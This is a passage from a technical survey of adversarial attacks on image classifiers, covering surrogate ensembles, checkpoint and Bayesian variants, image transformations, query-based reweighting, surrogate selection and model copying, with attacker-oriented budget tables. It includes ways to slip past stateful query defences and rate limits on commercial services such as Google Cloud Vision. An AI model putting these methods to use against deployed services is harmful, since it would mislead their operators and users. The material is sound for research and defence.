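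SEA's short running time depends on having all 20 models in memory before the attack starts. This is easy for image classifiers, because the 20 models take up about 4.8 GB, a fifth of the memory on a 24 GB consumer card. Most of the remaining memory goes to the intermediate values needed to compute gradients. An attacker who instead loads models from disk as needed spends an average of 3.7 seconds loading each one. Over ten steps, this adds about 2.2 minutes for the whole set of 1,000 images, if the attacker runs all the images through one selection of models before loading the next. With only two models per step, SEA took 5.3 minutes including loading time and succeeded in 82.4% of cases, about 10 percentage points more than an attack with four fixed models.

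Memory is also a softer limit than such measurements suggest, because an attacker can run the surrogates one after another. If the attack averages losses, the gradient of the average is simply the average of the gradients. The attacker computes one surrogate's gradient, which is no larger than the image, stores it, clears the memory and moves on to the next. Averaging logits requires two passes. With $T$ surrogates again,

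$$\nabla_x L\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_k l_k(x)\Big) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_k J_k(x)^\top v$$

where $J_k$ contains the derivatives of surrogate $k$'s logits with respect to the image and $v$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the averaged logits. In the first pass, the attacker collects the logits and calculates $v$, which for ImageNet is a list of 1,000 numbers. In the second, the attacker works backwards through each surrogate separately. Either way, the peak memory is roughly that of the largest single surrogate. The time still grows with the number of surrogates, so SEA's saving in gradient computations matters even to an attacker who has solved the memory problem.

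### Surrogates with billions of parameters

For large language models, the parameters themselves fill the memory. A model with 7 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 14 GB before it processes any input.

| 7-billion-parameter surrogates in memory | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for the parameters alone | 14 GB | 28 GB | 56 GB | 70 GB | 280 GB |

A 24 GB card has room for one 7-billion-parameter model, and an 80 GB card can hold five, with 10 GB left for intermediate values. An attack needs less memory than training because the attacker needs only the gradient with respect to the input and doesn't have to store a gradient for each parameter.

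An attacker using SEA with 20 of these models would need at least four 80 GB cards to hold them all, or would have to swap models in and out. Swapping in four models per step for ten steps means moving 560 GB, which takes just under two minutes at an assumed speed of 5 GB per second. Wang and colleagues used 300 steps for targeted attacks on images. With that many steps, the attacker would move 16,800 GB, and loading alone would take 56 minutes. The attacker can spread that time over many inputs by running all of them through one selection of models before swapping. Yang and colleagues tested SEA only with image classifiers as surrogates, so its gain with language models is unknown.

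### Random changes to one network

An attacker who has only one model can try to turn it into several. The method that takes the least computation is to alter the network at random while it runs. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks* (2018) does this in two ways. The first is dropout, which sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero. Developers normally use dropout during training to prevent overfitting, but here the attacker inserts it into every block of a trained network. The second applies to networks such as ResNets, in which a skip connection adds each block's input to its output. The attacker multiplies the input passing through this connection by a random number close to 1.

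Each new set of random numbers gives a slightly different network, called a ghost network. The attacker can use a new one at every step, so the attack computes no more gradients than an attack on the original network. SEA later saved computation in the same way with separately trained models. Ghost networks need no training data or further training, so they suit a downloaded model.

Ghost networks don't replace a real ensemble. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, they had an average success rate of 43.9%, compared with 66.8% for the plain four-network ensemble. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the small differences between the variants. Ghost networks may be more useful as an addition to real surrogates. When Yang and colleagues applied the method to four separate networks, the average success rate was 53.3%, compared with 45.2% for the ordinary momentum attack using the same four.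 The attack time rose from 5.4 to 7.2 minutes.

### Collecting weights from further training

LGV, short for "large geometric vicinity", produces variants that differ more. The attacker takes a trained network and continues training it with a high learning rate, which keeps the weights moving around the region near the original solution instead of settling at one point. The attacker saves the weights at intervals and then attacks the saved networks one after another in random order. This takes less computation than training several networks from scratch, but it requires training data.

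A Bayesian surrogate formalizes this idea. Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well. The posterior is a probability distribution over these settings that gives more probability to weights that fit the data better. An attacker can sample several sets of weights from the posterior to get several plausible networks with the same architecture.

Exact sampling is impossible for a network with millions of weights, so *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* uses an approximation called cSGLD. The attacker trains the surrogate with random noise added to each weight update and a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls. While the rate is high, the weights move to a new region. As it falls, they settle into a good solution there, and the attacker saves some samples before the next cycle. The attack then averages over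 the saved networks. According to the paper, this takes less computation than ensemble-based methods, but the attacker still has to train the surrogate this way and needs the data to do so.

A later method, More Bayesian Attack (MBA), approximates the posterior by fine-tuning an existing model once. Its average of 74.1% was the highest of all the ensemble methods in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, ahead of the plain ensemble of four networks.

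### Saved checkpoints

The checkpoint attack by Li and colleagues uses copies of a network's weights, called checkpoints, saved during ordinary training. Li and colleagues expect checkpoints from before the network overfits to transfer best, because they contain less of the knowledge that doesn't carry over to other networks.

They measure overfitting by the accuracy gap, the difference between a checkpoint's accuracy on the training images and on separate validation images. The attack then goes as follows:

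1. Train one network for 100 passes through the data and save checkpoints along the way.
2. Discard those whose validation accuracy is below 60% of the final value.
3. Give each remaining checkpoint $t$ an importance of

$$p_t = \frac{e^{-k\cdot \mathrm{gap}_t}}{\sum_i e^{-k\cdot \mathrm{gap}_i}}$$

4. Select checkpoints in order of importance until their total reaches 98%.
5. At each step of the attack, average the gradients of all the selected checkpoints with equal weights.

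With $k=1$, as in their experiments, and gaps measured in percentage points, a checkpoint with a gap of 2 points counts about 20 times as much as one with a gap of 5, so the weighting strongly favours less overfitted checkpoints.

The next table compares the attack with LGV and with four separate surrogates on ImageNet. The four were ResNet-18, Inception-v3 and two small vision transformers, ViT-Tiny and DeiT-Tiny. All attacks used plain iterative steps without momentum and a budget of 16/255.

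| Surrogates | Four convolutional targets | Four transformer targets |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate networks | 52.4% | 37.6% |
| The same four with AdaEA | 52.1% | 38.4% |
| LGV variants of ResNet-18 | 85.2% | 29.1% |
| Checkpoints of ResNet-18 | 89.1% | 33.3% |
| Checkpoints of ViT-Tiny | 40.7% | 45.9% |
| Checkpoints of both | 91.1% | 61.8% |

On convolutional targets, the checkpoints of one small ResNet were far more effective than four separate networks. The comparison favours the checkpoints because their attack uses many more gradients per step, and because two of the four networks are small transformers, which are poor surrogates for convolutional networks. When Li and colleagues equalised the number of gradients by drawing only four checkpoints at random for each step, the success rate fell to 82.1% on convolutional targets and 26.8% on transformers. That is still about 30 points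 above the four-network ensemble on convolutional targets, but 11 points below it on transformers.

Variety among the checkpoints can't be the whole explanation. On CIFAR-10, the checkpoints of one ResNet-18 reached 99.9%, compared with 98.2% for the 40 fully trained networks mentioned earlier. Those networks came from four architectures and should differ from each other at least as much as the checkpoints do. Li and colleagues argue that fully trained networks are too overfitted to be good surrogates. Their selection test supports this, since the average over the eight ImageNet targets was 61.2% with selection by accuracy gap, compared with 54.3% and 48.9% with two kinds of random selection.

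Developers often publish only the finished model, so the attacker usually can't download the earlier checkpoints and has to find data and train a network to get them. This still means training only one architecture instead of several.

LGV did much worse on CIFAR-10, where it averaged 62.3%, compared with 91.7% for an ordinary ensemble of four networks. In the ImageNet test, adding LGV variants of ViT-Tiny to those of ResNet-18 lowered the success rate on convolutional targets from 85.2% to 71.8%, whereas adding the corresponding checkpoints raised it slightly. These are Li and colleagues' measurements of a rival method, and *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* warns that evaluations in this field often need fairer comparisons and a wider choice of surrogates and targets.

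### Simulating other models during the attack

*Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces CORTA. The attacker looks for an adversarial example that would still work if the surrogate's parameters or representations were somewhat different, without collecting variants of the surrogate.

The first is a change in the weights, which shifts the boundaries between classes. Let $J_\theta$ contain the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. If every weight changes by a small random amount $\delta$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, independently of the others, the logits change by approximately $J_\theta\,\delta$, and the expected squared size of this change is

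$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J_\theta\,\delta\|^2 = \sigma^2\,\|J_\theta\|_F^2$$

where $\|J_\theta\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the derivatives. CORTA penalises this sum. The resulting adversarial example depends less on the exact weights, and the attacker doesn't have to generate a single altered network.

The second difference is in how networks represent an image internally. CORTA randomly blends the surrogate's internal values for the adversarial image with those for the original image, and averages over several blends. An example that still misleads the surrogate after blending should depend less on one network's particular features.

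The paper reports that CORTA, using only one surrogate, beat the best earlier method by 19.1 percentage points, and that it also outperforms ensemble attacks. But the 19.1 points apply to a single pair of models. Li and colleagues specify in another version of the abstract that the surrogate was ResNet-18, the target was the transformer Swin-B, and the dataset was CIFAR-100, which contains small pictures in 100 classes. The pair is a hard test because the architectures differ, but a gain on one pair may be well above the average, and it doesn't mean that CORTA beats every real ensemble by 19 points.

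### Changing the picture instead of the model

An attacker can also transform the image, rather than the network, before each gradient computation. The simplest method, DIM, resizes the image by a random amount and pads it back to its original size. Other methods scale the image's brightness, mix in a little of another image, or cut the image into blocks and shuffle them.

Mathematically, this resembles an ensemble. If $f$ is the surrogate and $\tau_i$ a transformation, then $f(\tau_i(x))$ is a new function of the image with its own gradient. Averaging the loss over $N$ transformations,

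$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(\tau_i(x)),\,y\big)$$

is the same as averaging it over $N$ surrogates that share their weights but process the image differently. A perturbation that works only at one exact position or size will fail on some of them, so the attack favours changes that survive the transformations.

Most of these methods work on a downloaded model without any training data. Wang and colleagues' benchmark lets us compare them with ensembles at a perturbation budget of 16/255. The ensemble's four surrogates were ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. The last column is the unweighted average over the benchmark's nine other networks, calculated from its figures. It excludes the surrogates so that fooling an ensemble's own members doesn't raise its score.

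| Attack | ViT | Nine other networks |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with momentum | 14.5% | 27.7% |
| Ghost Networks | 18.2% | 30.1% |
| ResNet-50 with DIM | 27.5% | 39.2% |
| LGV | 28.0% | 44.4% |
| Four networks with momentum | 32.2% | 52.2% |
| MBA | 53.7% | 63.0% |
| ResNet-50 with BSR (shuffled and rotated blocks) | 54.3% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-50 with OPS | 90.6% | 87.7% |

Wang and colleagues list the same four surrogates, including Inception-v3, for every ensemble attack, but Ghost Networks misled Inception-v3 in only 51.6% of cases. An attack computed on Inception-v3 would almost always mislead it, so Ghost Networks probably ran on ResNet-50 alone. LGV probably did too, since it misled Inception-v3 in 80.6% of cases. MBA's rate of 96.5% is not enough to tell whether it also ran on ResNet-50 alone.

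OPS, which combines transformations with random perturbations of the image, did far better with one network than the plain attack did with four. But the benchmark fixes only the number of steps, at ten, and allows any number of gradients per step. An attacker with four networks could also transform the image. The comparison therefore shows only that, for an attacker with one network and no transformations, adding a good transformation can help more than adding three networks.

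In Yang and colleagues' tests with a fixed four surrogates, adding DIM's random resizing to the attack raised the success rate from 72.6% to 86.5%, close to the 88.4% that SEA achieved with 20 models and no transformation. This took almost no extra time, because DIM uses only one random version of the image per step. With SSA, which randomly alters the image's frequency content, four surrogates reached 92.6%, nearly as much as all 20 models with momentum alone. However, SSA uses 20 transformed copies per step and took about 113 minutes instead of 5.4, so it suits an attacker who can't find more models but has plenty of time.

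### What the attacker needs for each method

A downloaded model usually comes without its training images or training history, so an attacker can't use some of these methods unless they can find suitable data.

| Method | Training data | Additional training |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost Networks | No | None |
| LGV | Yes | Some, at a high learning rate |
| Bayesian surrogate with cSGLD | Yes | A full run |
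| MBA | Yes | One run of fine-tuning |
| Checkpoints | Yes | A full run, unless the developer has published checkpoints |
| CORTA | No | None |
| Transformed images | Usually no | Usually none |

The exceptions in the last row are methods that train a separate network to choose or perform the transformations. Even with published checkpoints, the attacker would need either the developer's accuracy figures or some labelled images to measure the accuracy gap.

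Someone who has training data can also use it to improve one surrogate instead of making more. DRA fine-tunes a network so its gradients follow the distribution of the real images more closely. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, DRA with one fine-tuned ResNet-50 averaged 82.2% on the same nine networks, well above the four-network ensemble.

### What variants of one model cannot supply

All variants of a network share its architecture. Adversarial images made with ResNet-18 checkpoints fooled convolutional targets 89.1% of the time, but transformers only 33.3% of the time. Adding checkpoints of ViT-Tiny, a small and fairly weak transformer, raised the success rate on transformers to 61.8%. No selection of ResNet-18 checkpoints that Li and colleagues tested with the same plain attack came close to that rate.

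Yang and colleagues measured more directly how much a different architecture helps. They started with three convolutional networks (ResNet-101, DenseNet-161 and VGG-11), added a fourth model to the pool, and attacked two transformers with SEA.

| Fourth model | Success rate on DeiT-B | Success rate on PiT-B |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 69.9% |
| DenseNet-201 | 66.9% | 73.8% |
| ViT-B | 84.4% | 77.9% |
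| CaiT-S | 93.8% | 84.0% |

ViT-B and CaiT-S are transformers, like the targets. On DeiT-B, adding CaiT-S gained 30 points more than adding another ResNet. An attacker with one network should therefore look for a second with a different architecture before making many variants of the first, even if the second network is small.

Strong transformations can partly make up for a missing architecture, as when OPS reached 90.6% on ViT. But this result depends on the large perturbation budget, since OPS rarely misled a vision transformer at 4/255 in experiments by Hanrui Wang and colleagues.

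Variants also inherit what the original learned from its data. A class missing from the original is also missing from its checkpoints and ghost networks, so they don't help a targeted attack that needs that class. Variants trained on the same data share any weakness specific to that data, and averaging over them won't remove it. Variants of an undefended network also don't replace a defended surrogate. In *RobustBlack*, LGV almost always failed against the adversarially trained network.

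## What a limited number of queries adds

With a handful of queries, an attacker can largely determine whether the target has a defence instead of having to guess. For example, the attacker could send five LGV examples, each made from a different picture, and conclude that the target is defended if fewer than two succeed. Djilani and colleagues measured success rates on a ResNet-50 of 90.1% without adversarial training and 2.9% with it. At those rates, the conclusion would be wrong less than 1% of the time in either case. The target only has to return a label for each image. The result is less clear if the target is a vision transformer, because even an undefended one may resist most examples from a convolutional surrogate at a budget of 4/255.

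With more queries, the attacker can retry failed examples, reweight the ensemble, guide a search, select better surrogates or train a new one. These uses require anywhere from one query per picture to thousands.

### One check of success

A single query per picture shows the attacker which examples failed, though it doesn't improve them. This helps an attacker who can choose among several pictures. If 30% of examples transfer, ten pictures yield three working examples on average, and the chance that at least one works is 97%. The attacker needs no more surrogates than in a pure transfer attack, and the target only has to return a label.

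The check is useful only if failing it has minor consequences. If a platform closes an account after one rejected upload, the attacker cannot safely test an upload before the real attack.

### Several tries at the same picture

An attacker who needs one particular picture to work can compute several versions of it and send them one by one until the target makes the desired mistake. If each version succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of success within $n$ tries is

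$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Independent tries at 30% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one succeeds | 30% | 51% | 66% | 83% | 97% |

Five tries therefore raise the success rate from 30% to 83%, although the attacker learns nothing from each failure except that it failed.

Real tries are less independent, because they share the picture, the target and usually most of the surrogates. Suppose each try has a 60% chance of success on half the pictures, and attacks on the other half always fail. The average success rate for one try is still 30%, but five tries succeed on only 49.5% of the pictures, and more tries can't raise that above 50%. Whenever some pictures are harder than others, the formula overestimates the success rate of repeated tries if $p$ is the average success rate for one try.

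The tries should therefore differ as much as possible, for example by using different surrogates, image transformations or random starting perturbations. A large pool of surrogates helps because the attacker can draw separate groups from it. With four fixed surrogates, Yang and colleagues succeeded in 72.6% of cases. Two independent tries at that rate would succeed in 92.5%, so two separate groups of four could nearly match their full ensemble of 20. Groups drawn from the same few model families would have a lower combined success rate.

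### Searching over the ensemble's weights

BASES uses the target's scores to decide how much each surrogate should count. Cai, Song and colleagues, who proposed it in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, divide the attack into two problems. For given weights $w$ and a chosen label $t$, the attacker computes an example $x^*(w)$ from the weighted average of the surrogates' losses, as in an ordinary ensemble attack. The other problem is to find the weights for which this example gives the lowest loss on the target, $L(f_{\text{target}}(x^*(w)),\,t)$. The attacker has no gradient for the target and uses queries instead:

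1. Give all surrogates equal weights, compute the example and send it to the target.
2. If it fails, pick one surrogate. Compute one example with that surrogate's weight raised and another with it lowered, rescaling the weights so that they still add up to 1.
3. Send both examples. If neither works, keep the weights that gave the lower loss on the target.
4. Go on to another surrogate and repeat.

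The attacker then searches over 20 weights for an ensemble of 20 surrogates, instead of an image's 150,528 pixel values. One round over all 20 surrogates takes 40 queries after the initial one, so Cai and colleagues' limit of 50 allows little more than one round.

The targeted attacks used a perturbation budget of 16/255 and surrogate pools of 4, 10 and 20 ImageNet classifiers. The targets were VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50, and each test used 100 images. The table lists which surrogates came from the same families as the targets.

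| Pool | Surrogates from the targets' families | Time to compute one query | Targeted success within 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | VGG-16 | 2.4 seconds | Lowest of the three pools |
| 10 | VGG-16, DenseNet-161, ResNeXt-101 | 9.6 seconds | 98% on DenseNet-121 |
| 20 | VGG-13, VGG-16, DenseNet-161, DenseNet-201, ResNeXt-101 | 18 seconds | 96% on VGG-19, 100% on the other two |

The larger pools contain closer relatives of the targets as well as more models, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. An attacker on a specialised task who trains ten networks may not get the same benefit, because there is no guarantee that any of them will resemble the target. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that BASES needs a diverse ensemble, which they consider easy to obtain for image classification but possibly not for other tasks.

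With the pool of 20, they also compared BASES on 1,000 pictures with four other attacks that combine surrogates and queries. The others could make up to 500 queries per picture. P-RGF tries random directions weighted towards a surrogate's gradient. TREMBA uses surrogates to train a generator of perturbations, then searches over the generator's input. ODS looks for directions that change the class scores in varied ways, and GFCS follows surrogate gradients. The table gives the results for VGG-19.

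| Attack | Numbers to search over | Targeted: average queries | Targeted: success | Untargeted: average queries | Untargeted: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF | 7,500 | – | almost 0% | 156 | 93.5% |
| ODS | 1,000 | 261 | 49.0% | 38 | 99.9% |
| TREMBA | 1,568 | 92 | 89.2% | 2.4 | 99.7% |
| GFCS | 1,000 | 101 | 89.1% | 14 | 100.0% |
| BASES | 20 | 3.0 | 95.9% | 1.2 | 99.8% |

BASES needed about a thirtieth as many queries as its closest competitors for targeted attacks, but much of this advantage probably comes from its first query, which is an ordinary ensemble attack with 20 equally weighted surrogates. In the 100-picture test, that query alone produced the chosen label on VGG-19 for 54% of the pictures.

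The averages also show that the scores can have contributed little to the easier attacks. The second and third queries raise and lower one weight regardless of the scores from the first, so the scores can't influence the attack until the fourth query. On DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50, targeted attacks took 1.8 queries on average. The average would have been higher if more than 27% of the pictures had needed a fourth query, so at least 73% succeeded within three. Untargeted attacks took 1.2 queries on average, so at least 80% succeeded on the first.

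In another test, Cai and colleagues gave the attacker the exact gradient of the target's loss with respect to the weights. This worked about as well as changing one weight at a time. So where BASES fails, more precise feedback about the weights would probably not help, and the attacker needs different surrogates.

### BASES on Google Cloud Vision and without scores

Google Cloud Vision is a commercial service that labels pictures. It usually returns ten labels per picture, ranked by probability, from a list that Cai and colleagues did not know. They attacked 100 pictures that the service had labelled correctly, using 20 ImageNet surrogates and a perturbation budget of 12/255. The attack changed the top label in 91% of cases, after an average of 2.9 queries. The TREMBA paper had reported 8 queries in a similar test.

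The attack was untargeted, so any change in the top label counted as a success. Google's labels are so detailed that the new label may be a near-synonym of the old one, so the 91% success rate probably overstates how often the service mislabeled the image. A targeted attack would be harder to guide, because the service returns no score for a chosen label outside the top ten.

BASES can also produce examples for targets that return only a label. Cai and colleagues ran the weight search against VGG-19, which stood in for the real target, and saved the perturbation from every query. They then tried these perturbations in order on six other networks, and misled five of them almost every time. On the sixth, the vision transformer ViT-L-16, success rose from 18% after the first perturbation to 63% after the last.

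The transformer result shows that the outcomes of such tries are strongly correlated. If each try had an independent 18% chance of success, five would reach 63%, and 50 would succeed almost every time. Many of the saved perturbations presumably failed on the same pictures, because they all came from neighbouring weights and from one pool of 20 networks with only one vision transformer.

### TransferBench: reweighting against simple checking

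BASES improved as it made more queries, but so would a series of attempts that ignored the scores. Comparing the two shows whether the feedback helps. *TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) made this comparison in a benchmark of ensemble attacks that use few queries.

They argue that earlier evaluations favoured the attacks in three ways: the surrogates resembled the target, the target was weak, and there was no test of whether the queries were necessary. Their own benchmark has 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (the project page counts 16), with 15 attacks and 11 target models. The settings fall into three groups:

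- In the similar cases, the surrogates and the target come from related architectures.
- In the dissimilar cases, they come from different families.
- In the robust cases, the target has a defence against adversarial examples.

The composition of the pool mattered most. Surrogates similar to the target transferred well, but success fell sharply when they came from other families. Brau and colleagues conclude that this similarity, not the design of the attack, accounts for most of the gains in earlier work. In all three groups, the existing methods did worse than simple baselines, and the researchers call attacking defended models an open problem. *RobustBlack* reports a consistent result for BASES, which hardly ever misled an adversarially trained network even with ten ordinary surrogates and feedback.

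The simplest baseline is the naive average, an ensemble attack that gives every surrogate the same fixed weight. Brau and colleagues report that refining the attack with queries never improved on this baseline. Using queries to check whether the attack had fooled the target, without updating the weights, worked better than the refinement strategies. They are slightly more cautious in the abstract, where they write that refinement offers ["little to no benefit"](S8).

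Several things could explain this. When BASES changes one weight out of 20, the two new examples are nearly the same as the old one and tend to fail for the same reasons. An attacker who ignores the scores can make each try quite different. Reweighting also shifts the attack towards whichever surrogates helped on the last query, which loses some of the protection that averaging provides. And if the pool contains no surrogate similar to the target, changing the weights cannot make up for its absence.

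The finding casts doubt on a whole line of research. Brau and colleagues list eight earlier attacks of this type. Six used only three or four surrogates, while DSWEA used 10 and BASES used 20. With three or four surrogates, an attacker has few weights to adjust, so reweighting can improve the attack even less. For small budgets, the results in *TransferBench* support keeping the weights equal, spending the queries on checking, and putting the remaining effort into finding a surrogate from the target's family.

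### Following a surrogate's gradient

With score feedback, an attacker can also build up the perturbation in small steps, querying the target at each one. In GFCS, the attacker uses the surrogate's gradient at the current picture to choose a trial step, and keeps the step if the target's scores move toward the attacker's goal. If the surrogate gradients stop helping, GFCS falls back on ODS to try more varied directions.

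Even a poor surrogate gradient is better than a random direction. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any given gradient has an average size of about 0.002. Yang and colleagues measured 0.006 between surrogates, which is three times as large. The attacker can use the target's scores to identify the steps that worked and accumulate only those.

One surrogate can be enough for an untargeted attack. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto, who developed GFCS, attacked a VGG-16 with a ResNet-152 as the only surrogate and succeeded in 99.9% of cases, with a median of 6 queries. Both networks are convolutional, so this is not a hard case for transfer. Targeted attacks need many more queries. In the comparison by Cai and colleagues, GFCS needed between 76 and 101 queries on average, depending on the target, and succeeded in 89% to 95% of cases. Brau and colleagues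 include GFCS in their list of attacks, so their doubts about query feedback apply to it too.

ECLIPSE, from *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025), relies even less on the surrogate. The attacker uses it only to make a heat map of the regions that matter for the classification, then estimates the target's gradient by changing individual pixel values in those regions and comparing scores. In their experiment, the surrogate was a DenseNet-201 that had learned only 12 ImageNet classes. The attack needs many queries, because each pixel value tested takes one.

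Other methods learn more from the surrogates before the first query. CGAttack learns a probability distribution over perturbations on surrogates, reuses part of it on the target and adjusts the rest with queries. MCGAttack trains a generator across several surrogate tasks so that the generator can adapt quickly to a new target. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes both as ways to reduce the many queries needed by attacks that rely on feedback alone.

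### Choosing surrogates with 200 ordinary pictures

An attacker with a large pool may prefer to spend queries once, before making any adversarial examples, to find the surrogates most similar to the target. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon, in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, propose a score for this called FiT. It multiplies two quantities:

$$\mathrm{FiT}(s,t,x) = \mathrm{ModSim}(s,t) \times \mathrm{TransQ}(s,x)$$

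ModSim measures how similarly surrogate $s$ and target $t$ label 200 ordinary pictures. It needs only labels, so an outside attacker can use it when they cannot compute CKA. TransQ measures how well an adversarial example made from picture $x$ on surrogate $s$ transfers to the other models in the attacker's pool. It needs no queries. The attacker then picks the surrogates with the highest scores for each picture.

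Maho and colleagues tested this on 48 ImageNet models and 100 pictures, and left out surrogates with an architecture similar to the target's. Instead of fixing a perturbation budget, they measured how far the attacker had to move each picture in the surrogate's direction before the target changed its label. They assumed that the attacker could find this smallest change exactly, which in practice takes a few more queries per picture. They compared the result with a white-box attack on the target and with a label-feedback attack that used 2,000 queries per picture:

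$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j \left(d_j^{\text{transfer}} - d_j^{\text{query}}\right)}{\sum_j \left(d_j^{\text{white-box}} - d_j^{\text{query}}\right)}$$

where $d_j$ is the size of the change to picture $j$. A score of 1 means that the transfer attack needs changes as small as the white-box attack does, and 0 means that it is no better than the query attack. If it needs larger changes than the query attack, the score is negative. The table gives the average scores when the examples come from DIM, the attack that randomly resizes the picture.

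| How the attacker chooses surrogates | Preliminary queries | One surrogate | Three surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| ModSim alone | 200 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| TransQ alone | 0 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| FiT | 200 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Best possible choice | – | 0.52 | 0.72 |

A single random surrogate did worse than 2,000 label-only queries, but three random ones did considerably better, so an attacker with a few models can save many queries. Careful selection also helps. Against one target, xCiT-nano, three surrogates chosen with FiT scored 0.56, while an ensemble of 20 random ones scored 0.47.

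However, almost all the benefit of FiT comes from TransQ. The 200 queries add only 0.02 to the score, much less than the variation between targets. They add 0.01 to 0.03 for the two other attacks that Maho and colleagues tested. An attacker can therefore select surrogates nearly as well without querying the target, by checking which ones produce examples that transfer to other models in the pool.

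The choice of surrogate affects how visibly the attack alters the picture. For a photograph of a tram and the target DPN-92, the surrogate that FiT selected required an average change of 7.5 per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale, compared with 33.3 for a random surrogate and 128.7 for the worst one. However, on about 40% of the pictures, another surrogate worked better than the one that was best overall for the target.

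### Training a copy from the target's answers

All these methods assume that the attacker has at least one useful surrogate. An attacker who has none can train one on the target's outputs, as Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues described in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017). The attacker sends the target a set of inputs, records the labels it returns and trains a network to reproduce them. The attacker then creates new inputs by shifting the old ones in directions to which the copy's output is sensitive, queries the target for their labels and trains the copy again. After training, the attacker can use the copy like any other surrogate.

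An attacker can use the target's answers in place of training labels, which are expensive to collect in fields such as medical imaging. The answers also come from the target's own list of labels, which removes the mismatch between surrogate and target labels that makes many targeted attacks impossible. But the attacker still needs suitable inputs, so someone without access to scans can't copy a scan classifier just by querying it.

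No fixed number of queries guarantees a good copy of the target, but experiments by Li and colleagues give a rough idea of how many might be needed. In their work, 5,000 labelled pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, were enough to train a useful surrogate. If the target had supplied those labels, the attacker would have needed 5,000 queries. The attacker makes these queries only once, so over attacks on 1,000 pictures they average five per picture.

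The attacker can also train several architectures on the same saved answers without further queries. These networks are less varied than independently developed models, but all of them are trained on the actual target's behaviour. Copying a defended target is less promising. Labels for ordinary pictures give little information about how the target responds to adversarial ones, so a copy probably needs adversarial training of its own to match the target well.

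*Contract And Conquer* (2026) uses a surrogate that only has to match the target near one picture. The attacker draws a random sample from a separate dataset, keeps the pictures closest to the one under attack and has the target label them. The attacker then trains the surrogate on these labels and the target's label for the original picture, and runs the momentum attack on it. If the resulting example fails, the attacker trains and attacks again. A local surrogate has to match the target on a smaller range of pictures than a general one, but the attacker has to query the target and train again for every new picture attacked.

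Someone who already has good surrogates gains less from this kind of training. According to *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, methods that fine-tune existing surrogates on the target's answers improve only very slightly.

With thousands of queries per picture, an attacker can also work without surrogates, so the attack doesn't depend on how closely a surrogate resembles the target. The Square Attack changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that improve the scores. AdvFlow searches with a generative model the attacker trained beforehand. But searching the full image for a targeted attack can take millions of queries.

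### How services shrink the budget

The number of queries an attacker can make depends on the service as much as on the method. Suppose an attacker wants to alter 1,000 pictures, and the service allows 100 queries an hour and charges $1 per thousand queries.

| Method | Total queries | Time | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three queries per picture | 3,000 | 30 hours | $3 |
| One copy of the target | 5,000 | 50 hours | $5 |
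| Label-feedback attack, 2,000 queries per picture | 2,000,000 | 2.3 years | $2,000 |

Here the rate limit rules out the last method long before the charge does. But charges have limited research too. To save money, TREMBA's developers allowed only 500 queries per picture on Google Cloud Vision, compared with up to 10,000 in their main experiments.

An operator can also use a stateful defence, which stores recent inputs, or short summaries of them, and raises an alarm when too many new inputs closely resemble earlier ones. Panebianco and colleagues point out that repeated queries expose an attack to such defences. They add that newer methods such as OARS can evade these defences, but that a firewall may still detect a sudden rise in traffic.

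An attacker's risk of detection depends on what the queries look like. GFCS sends a long series of nearly identical pictures, which is the pattern a stateful defence detects. Three tries at one picture are harder to distinguish from a user's repeated uploads of the same photograph. The 200 pictures for FiT are unaltered and unrelated, so only their number could attract attention. An attacker who trains a general copy on ordinary pictures has the same advantage until they start sending altered versions of earlier inputs.

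A classifier can recognise some altered pictures individually. Panebianco and colleagues trained one to detect adversarial examples by their frequency content, using 150 examples from each of four query attacks. It separated Square Attack examples from unaltered pictures almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on ECLIPSE examples. If a service rejects a suspicious picture without labelling it, the attacker uses up a query and learns almost nothing.

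Compression causes a similar problem, because a service that compresses each upload may erase the small trial steps a search depends on. In the same study, JPEG compression lowered the target's confidence in the false label by less than 0.3 for 89% of the ECLIPSE examples, but for only 4% of those from SimBA, which makes many small separate changes.

### Realistic methods by budget and pool

The table matches methods to the attacker's resources. Query budgets are per image unless the entry gives a total, and each method needs only the target's predicted labels unless the entry mentions scores. None of these methods reliably misleads a well-defended target when all the surrogates are undefended.

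| Query budget | No surrogate | One or two surrogates | Several varied surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Train a surrogate on public or collected data | Transform the picture during the attack | Equal-weight ensemble, with a changing selection if memory is short |
| One check | Train a surrogate as above, then discard failed examples | Transform the picture, then discard failed examples | Equal-weight ensemble, then discard failed examples |
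| A few to fifty | Combine the budgets for many pictures to train one copy | Repeated tries with different transformations; GFCS for untargeted attacks if scores are available | Repeated tries with equal weights and different surrogates; BASES is an option with scores, but has no clear advantage |
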